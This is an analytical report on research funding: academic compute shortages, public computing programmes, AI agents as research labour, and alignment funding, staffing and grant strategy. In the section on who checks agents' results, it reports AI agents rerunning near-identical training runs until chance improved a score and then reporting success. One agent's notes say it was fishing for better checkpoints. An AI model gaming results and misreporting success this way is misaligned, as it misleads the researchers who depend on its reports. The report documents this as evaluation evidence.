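| 410 million | 576 | $1,440 | 41 | 1,250 |
| 1 billion | 768 | $1,920 | 31 | 937 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,880 | $7,200 | 8 | 250 |
| 6.9 billion | 6,144 | $15,360 | 3 | 117 |

Suppose a PI wants to compare four ways of training the largest of these models. The four runs cost about $61,000, so a PI with $65,000 can afford one such comparison, but $60,000 is not enough. The industry team could afford 29 comparisons. It would presumably test its most promising ideas first, so its returns would diminish with later comparisons.

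The biggest models are out of reach for both the grant holder and the industry team. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, report that training a widely used model can cost tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million run would take 20 million H100-hours, 833 times what the grant can buy. The industry team would need more than two years to complete it on its 1,000 GPUs.

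The computing resources needed for a given experiment fall over time. Training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that with better software settings, four A100s (the generation before the H100) could do it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. But the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. A university can therefore fall further behind current research even as older experiments become easier for it to repeat.

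### How the gap opened

GPUs became central to AI after 2012, when a team that trained its model on them won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied who benefited, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used trends at conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences without the rise of deep learning, the method that GPUs made practical.

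Large technology firms together published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate predicted, and the 50 highest-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The comparison removes trends that affected all of computer science, but it can't isolate the effect of compute, because deep learning also made AI more profitable, and firms hired professors and collected data that universities lacked. Ahmed and Wahed attribute only part of the gap to compute, based on the topics each group wrote about.

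Hiring has probably contributed a good deal to the gap. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight to industry. If so, a university that bought more GPUs might still lack people to use them.

Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable AI models and identified those in the top quarter of their time for training compute. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. According to BCG, a consultancy, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that industry produces over 90% of notable frontier models. These figures describe universities' share of the largest models, which can fall even while universities' own compute grows.

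The gap is smaller in ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in April 2024. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting compute. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower. The team recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so people frustrated by a shortage may have been more likely to answer.

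Hardware has improved since then, mainly because GPUs themselves have become more powerful. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported their GPUs, the median set-up was about 14 times as powerful in 2025 as in 2020. The 2025 median was still equivalent to only about four A100s, and only 12% of the papers that reported how many GPUs they used had nine or more.

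### Public computing programmes

Several governments now provide compute to universities. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads, supported more than 700 projects in its two-year pilot, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). As part of NAIRR, Nvidia gives researchers sole use of at least four of its eight-GPU DGX machines for at least a month. The minimum is therefore 32 GPUs for a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours, worth about $58,000 at the H100 price. The sample grant's equipment money would buy about as many hours, but a researcher who can use 32 GPUs at once can finish a large run in days rather than months.

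NSF is making the programme more permanent. In September 2026 it launched an operations centre to widen access to the resource (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier, NSF had announced regional computing hubs, which it describes as partnerships that include state and local governments. The $100 million hubs programme will start with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

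If NSF spent the whole $100 million on H100 time, it could give about 1,670 groups $60,000 each, or pay for two $50 million training runs. Programmes of this size can bring many groups above the lower compute thresholds, but they cannot give universities in general enough compute to work at the frontier.

Britain has its own AI Research Resource. France's public computing body, GENCI, helped support BigScience, an open research project that ran from 2021 to 2022. Switzerland plans to provide 10,000 H100s for its universities, a large number for a country its size, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Renting that many for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $219 million.

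Universities do not always use the GPUs they have. The National Research Platform, through which American campuses share equipment, had 1,465 GPUs in 2025, of which 800 were in use on an average day, according to CENIC, California's research network. Yet some researchers surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. 41% of respondents could not link machines together for a larger job. Average use can be low even when researchers lack enough suitable GPUs at the moment they need them. A funder might gain more from better sharing and faster connections than from buying more chips.

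### Compute, papers and citations

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Citations were only weakly related to the number of GPUs, but more strongly related to total processing speed. At the one conference that published its rejections, rejected papers had used slightly less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

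Only about one paper in six reported the number of GPUs used. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors, 46% of those who had reported a number said they had used more, partly for experiments they left out of the paper.

Chen and colleagues ranked papers by computing capability, measured as the theoretical speed of the largest set-up each paper reported. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the top 20% accounted for 84–90% of the reported capability but only 27–32% of citations. After adjustment for topic, conference, year and team size, a paper with ten times the capability had about 19% more citations. This is an elasticity of about 0.075, so doubling the GPUs goes with about 5% more citations. In a different model, which gives more weight to highly cited papers, the difference was 61% for a tenfold increase in capability. Compute may therefore matter more for the most successful papers than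 for typical ones.

GPUs are only part of a paper's cost, so an elasticity of 0.075 does not necessarily mean severely diminishing returns to total spending. Suppose a paper costs $100,000 in staff time and $2,000 in compute. Using ten times as much compute raises the total from $102,000 to $120,000, or by 18%. If that caused 19% more citations, the extra GPUs would be worth their price. For a paper with the same staff costs but $200,000 of compute, a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the total cost by seven.

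Neither study shows that compute caused the citations. Strong groups and famous companies can get more GPUs, and other researchers might cite their papers anyway. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier citations in a subset of the papers, the association between compute and citations fell by only about an eighth. This suggests that past reputation explains little of the association, though better-equipped groups may differ in ways that earlier citations don't measure.

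Other errors make compute look less important than it is. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether a set-up of eight GPUs ran for an hour or for three months. Selection by reviewers also hides some of the benefit of compute. If a conference accepts papers with either an excellent idea or an impressively large experiment, the accepted papers that used few GPUs will have better ideas on average.

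The biggest gap in this evidence is research that was never done. A group that can't afford an experiment never writes the paper, so the missing work doesn't appear in the data as a poorly cited paper with few GPUs. These studies compare only projects that were feasible with the hardware available, so they would find a weak relationship between compute and citations even if minimum compute requirements were preventing much good work.

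*Powering Innovation* avoids part of this problem by studying whole universities before and after they gained access to high-performance computing. These universities became significantly more efficient at turning resources into research than other universities did. But the computing platforms also attracted leading researchers, so some of the gain may have come at the expense of other universities. A public programme with more good applicants than GPUs could get firmer evidence by choosing among them by lottery.

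### Which research needs a lot of compute

Hao and colleagues found that only papers on pre-training, 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Another 36% adapted already trained models, and 49% studied how models behave or perform in use. For much of this work, the strength of the model researchers can study matters more than the number of GPUs they have.

| Research | Main requirement |
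|---|---|
| Comparing methods of pre-training | Compute for many complete runs |
| Testing what the strongest models can do | Paid access to those models |
| Studying how a model works internally | Its parameters, and enough GPUs to run it |
| Theory, or experiments on small models | Little compute |

Universities have long relied on models that companies release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. A company that releases a model in effect pays the fixed cost of training for everyone who uses it.

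Many of the strongest models are available only through the servers of the companies that built them. Researchers can pay to send these models questions but can't inspect their parameters. Chen and colleagues warn that papers based on such access may report using no GPUs even though they depend on a huge amount of the company's compute. The companies also decide what outsiders may see and how much they pay.

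Researchers' current work is a poor guide to what they would do with more compute. Only 17% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, but most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments. Some of those experiments would probably be valuable. Researchers first attributed the success of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, to the design of its training objective. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that this design mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to train such models, someone might have discovered this sooner.

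Besiroglu and colleagues want public programmes to favour work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety, outside scrutiny of large models and risky new approaches. Such work seems a better use of limited compute than helping universities build slightly smaller versions of commercial models.

### Buying research labour from AI agents

Labs can now also use compute to do some of the work of a postdoc or student, by running AI agents. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running an experiment, reading the results and deciding what to try next. A PI can start ten agents in an afternoon without recruiting anyone, and stop them when the money runs out.

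AI companies already do this on a large scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that the amount of text OpenAI's models generated per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. That figure measures how much labour the researchers used, and is weak evidence of how much they discovered.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model did all the coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

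Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the GPU time to reach the same score. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, which was mostly salary. The $115,000 for postdocs and graduate students in the sample R01 budget would pay for about 400 of the model's attempts.

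Compute makes up a larger share of the cost when labour is cheap. Forty H100-hours cost $100, which is about 1% of the cost of an expert's attempt but up to 35% of the cost of the agent's. If agents replace much of the staff time in AI research, a laboratory's access to GPUs will limit its output more than it does now.

A program scored every solution quickly and reliably, which was an important advantage for agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a truly new component. The experts' solutions had none either, so this may be due more to the problems than to any weakness of the models.

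### Who checks the results?

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each, about $7,500 at $2.50 an hour, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Their task was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

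Both agents reported success, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, came closer but did not match it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate GPU budget. The agents completed all the engineering unaided, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These reviewers knew that an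 AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, but the AI reviewers that the agents used to check their own work never recommended acceptance either.

Both agents finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent, so the marginal return on a larger budget was probably close to zero. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small tests, then responded to criticism by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also failed, in much the same way.

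Agents can propose far more experiments than a PI could run, but choosing among them is still difficult. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to suggest and rank experiments that built on seven recent papers. Of 415 suggestions, AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The experiments the agents ranked first were not shown to be better than the ones they had written down first. Teams of agents cost more than single agents and did not clearly produce better proposals.

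Agents therefore ease the limit on how much work a PI can supervise when a program can score the results. Otherwise, the limit mostly becomes how much work the PI can check. Kirgis and colleagues note that a thorough review of one project takes an expert days. If a review takes 16 hours and a PI can spend 20 hours a week on reviews for 48 weeks a year, the PI can check 60 projects a year. At $3,000 each, those projects would cost $180,000. Spending more than that on agents would produce papers that nobody has checked. The PI could hire postdocs to check more, but would then have to supervise them.

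This limit may not last. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best models' efficiency relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months. If agents become reliable enough for a PI to check only one project in ten, the same 20 hours a week would cover 600 projects a year, and the $1.8 million bill would become the tighter limit.

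## Alignment: what a very large budget could buy

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes work on misuse, security and policy, and most counts of people and money are for AI safety as a whole. The field is small, and its funding is growing much faster than its workforce. Nobody appears to have measured how an alignment group's output changes with its budget, so the studies of biologists and chemists are the nearest guide to what more money would buy.

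### People and money

In September 2025 about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Another 490 or so worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. These figures are probably too low, because they cover only organisations known for safety work and leave out most Chinese groups and many university researchers who do relevant work under another name. They include just 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic.

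The number of groups able to lead a project is even less certain. The 68 organisations are a low estimate. A high estimate comes from the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But the winners included economists and mathematicians, and many applicants had presumably never led an alignment project.

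Philanthropists' spending is easier to trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
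| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The totals are rough. Some money appears twice because one funder passed it to another. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants by November 2026, and the $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview later took down.

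Funding totals depend even more on what is counted. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects from Open Philanthropy in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments for that year at $168 million. The second figure is 14 times as large because it includes security and "fieldbuilding", which covers training and recruitment. On that wider definition, its commitments rose to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026.

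Much of the new money is in very large grants. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory and experiments under Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Kairos, which helps people enter the field, has $50 million for two years. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

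Government programmes are smaller. The Alignment Project has £27 million from governments, companies and charities, and has funded 60 projects. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. These sums exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research, for which there seems to be no reliable public total.

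Dividing the philanthropic totals by the roughly 1,110 people counted in 2025 gives about $0.5 million per person for that year and $1.7 million for 2026. The second figure overstates annual spending per person, because the workforce has grown since 2025 and many of the new grants cover several years. But expected giving still more than tripled in a year, while the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year.

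### Proposals for far more

Some people want governments to spend on the scale of a wartime project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) argues that normal government procedures would be too slow. *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, calls for a similar project to back many neglected approaches at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a new national centre that would go beyond the government's existing AI standards body. The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison, because the physicists of 1942 knew what they had to build and how they would test it, while alignment researchers are less sure of both.

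*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* says that governments spend 8,000 times less on alignment than on their armed forces, and that they can justify this only if they think AI is 8,000 times less dangerous. This does not follow, because a sensible budget depends on what the next dollar would achieve. A government could think AI more dangerous than war and still have few good ways to spend money on alignment. The letter may be right that alignment deserves far more money, but showing this would require evidence about marginal returns.

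### Ten times the money

The next table applies the earlier power law, with elasticity b, to each group and adds up the groups' outputs. It is not a forecast. Every row assumes a tenfold increase in the total budget and gives output as a multiple of the field's present output.

| Use of the money | b = 0.4 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same groups, each with ten times the money | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Twice as many groups, each with five times the money | 3.8 | 6.2 |
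| Twice as many groups, the new ones half as productive | 2.9 | 4.6 |

An elasticity of 0.4 is about what the Canadian study of small and large grants found for papers in animal biology, and 0.7 is towards the upper end of the estimates for papers. For new groups to be a better use of the money than the existing ones, they must be at least 32% as productive if the elasticity is 0.4, and at least 62% as productive if it is 0.7. Adding groups that are half as productive would therefore raise output only if returns diminish quickly.

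Rising pay would reduce every figure. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for staff, and Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. If pay and other prices rose by half, ten times the money would buy 6.7 times the resources, and the results for the same groups would fall to 2.1 and 3.8.

Few laboratories in any of the studies grew tenfold, so the real elasticity over that range could be quite different. Five times the output would also not mean five times the chance of solving alignment, and the chance might not rise at all if every group relied on the same mistaken idea.

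### Is money still scarce?

Resolution's founders write in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the enormous gap in capital between nonprofits and AI companies has long hampered safety research.

Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, disagrees about the present. He writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years but lack people who can find and vet projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

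The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they weren't fully funded if money was available. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, that its staff have no time to keep checking whether each grantee can use more, and that other groups could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet its standard. For a funder, the last explanation amounts to diminishing returns, while the others mean that useful work is going unfunded even though the money exists.

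Application figures suggest that money is scarcest for small projects. In 2026 the grantmaking.ai programme received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 of them, according to Manifund. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so the programme did not fund at least 58 endorsed projects. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, a thousandth of what philanthropists expect to give this year. Another fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants for research on corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or shut it down.

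Larger funders have also found more to support than they expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million, then recommended $63 million in grants. But it had gained a second major donor, so its evaluators may have had more money to give away.

### Leaders and mentors

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, has made the most detailed case that people are the limit. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and they described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even organisations with money to spare could not take on many juniors without a fall in quality, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Jon Lorsch's "bandwidth" problem in biology laboratories was much the same. The interviews give impressions, not measurements,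 but MATS trains junior researchers and had little reason to exaggerate a shortage of senior ones.

Many people want to enter the field. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. These rates overstate how many people are turned away, because many applicants probably apply to several programmes.

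*Industrializing a small field* (2026) cites Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because mentoring does not scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for.

MATS also has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, or little more than one fellow each, while the average PI in the British biology survey had three doctoral students and two postdocs. Alignment mentors usually have another full-time job, so they may lack the spare time to supervise more fellows. A funder could reduce the time each fellow needs from a mentor by paying for research managers, who need not be outstanding researchers but are also hard to find.

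Graduates of these programmes mostly stay in the field:

- MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security.
- Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and put the figure at around 80%, but calls this a quick and partly subjective estimate.
- Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its own fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published their work and over 35% later joined the company full-time.

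These figures don't show what the fellows would have done without the programmes. Programmes that accept one applicant in twenty or thirty would have successful graduates even if they taught nothing. In a MATS alumni survey, 32 people said the programme improved their skills and 30 said it strengthened their résumés, so part of the benefit may come from helping employers choose whom to hire. Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff, as economists did at NIH, would give a better estimate of the effect, though MATS would have to combine several cohorts.

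The retention figures are also hard to reconcile with the counts of people working in the field. If 80% of this year's 2,000 or more fellows stayed, they would outnumber everyone counted in 2025. Either far fewer than 80% will find jobs, or the field is larger than the counts suggest.

Training new leaders takes longer than training new researchers. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, and more than 500 researchers have produced over 30 of them. At a rate of 30 per 500 researchers, doubling the 68 technical organisations would take about 1,100 fellows. There are enough fellows this year, but most come from other programmes that may do less well, and few will be ready to lead for several years. Resolution's founders admit that a shortage of experienced researchers makes it hard to start new groups, and that their own hiring may make the shortage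 worse.

### Good questions

It is also possible that nobody knows what to work on. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, go further in *The Problem*. They expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction, and they call for an aggressive policy response to prevent this.

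Coefficient Giving, by contrast, sees "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". These views are compatible, because a project can be worth funding without leading to a full solution. Most technical groups in Teichman's interviews wanted people who could quickly run experiments on existing research programmes, which suggests they had more questions than staff, though perhaps few of those questions were important. A majority also expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

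Funders can pay people to look for new ideas, but they can't guarantee that any will be found. The Alignment Project's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems, and a Stanford team trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Coefficient Giving has approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If a shortage of ideas is what limits progress, recruiting such people makes more sense than enlarging existing teams, even though established scientists are expensive to redirect.

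### Compute and access to models

Resolution argues that alignment researchers will increasingly depend on compute and on access to the strongest models. It expects to achieve the most by automating research, which means paying for a lot of work by AI models. It planned to raise $100–150 million at first and at least ten times as much if automation succeeds. It also expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from groups without strong security, and a large organisation can afford that security more easily than a small one.

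Coefficient Giving seems to agree in part. It made $52 million of Resolution's grant conditional on hiring and compute needs, and it encourages other grantees to ask for more compute. The Alignment Project offers its grantees computing power and model credits for experiments that UK AISI describes as "beyond typical academic reach".

Anthropic's fellowship suggests that a lot of useful work needs less money. Each fellow gets about $15,000 of compute a month for four months, for a total of about $60,000, which matches the equipment money in the sample R01 budget. Fellows have studied how models pass on traits through apparently unrelated data and built open-source tools for tracing what happens inside a model. But they also had mentors at Anthropic, so the same $60,000 might achieve less elsewhere.

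Access to the leading companies is harder to buy than compute. Teichman was told that building safety methods into commercial models cannot be studied outside those companies. If such work matters most, a large gift to universities would not remove the main limit, which is lack of access.

### Which biomedical findings transfer?

The reasons returns diminish probably apply to alignment better than the estimates of b do. Alignment researchers, like biologists, have limited time and will try the best ideas first. But the estimates mostly describe laboratories with one leader. Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, about seven times what the median PI in NIH's top 1% received in 2020. An organisation with that much money can have many research leaders, and Resolution plans to give a handful of directors their own teams and wide freedom. Money that adds leaders within an organisation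 works more like money for new laboratories, where returns may diminish much less.

Alignment is also preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards of success. This favours many small grants, because reviewers who can't tell which approach is right have little reason to give one group ten times as much as another, and independent groups are less likely to share a mistake. Resolution's founders similarly think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They hope to avoid this by pursuing several approaches within one organisation, though people who work together and report to the same director may come to think alike.

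But a funder could soon run out of good small projects. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of no more than £450,000. Funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, or roughly $25 million. Resolution's $160 million would have paid for about 265 projects of that size, so most of it would have gone to proposals that had not been shortlisted. Later rounds will attract new applicants, and some of the rejected proposals may have been better than they looked, but reviewers would have to identify the good ones.

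Small grants also take more of the grantmakers' time per dollar. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety and makes quick grants, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by November 2026, or about $7,200 each. It would need about 22,000 grants of that size to give away the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution in six weeks.

The lack of agreed measures of success makes both strategies riskier. Major AI conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 370 in 2024, but nobody can say how much closer those papers brought the field to aligned AI. A biomedical funder can at least use citations as a rough guide to which scientists should get more money. An alignment funder who did the same might reward whatever is fashionable, and one who gives a large team $100 million may be unable to tell whether it is succeeding. Resolution thinks theory can help because researchers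 can check a result against both a proof and an experiment, but it accepts that its proofs will describe simplified cases.

Large teams are better placed to meet a company's security requirements and to make an idea work on a commercial model, but independent groups can more easily pursue methods that companies neglect and publish unfavourable findings about those companies' products. When OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it accepted that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe.

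A short deadline favours large existing teams. In the biomedical studies, the benefits of new money often took three to five years to appear. If very powerful AI arrives within three years, researchers who start training now may contribute little, while an established group can hire experienced staff within months. Resolution adds that groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, while colleagues in one building can talk every day. But a funder in a hurry should expect to pay more for each result.

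If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, the aftermath of the NIH doubling becomes more relevant. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026, and several of its largest grants last only two or three years. If it stopped increasing its giving, thousands of recent fellows could end up competing for few openings, as biomedical postdocs did after 2003. One Coefficient Giving team is planning for powerful AI within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work over different possible dates. For the later dates, raising spending more slowly and making longer grants would probably buy more research for the same money.
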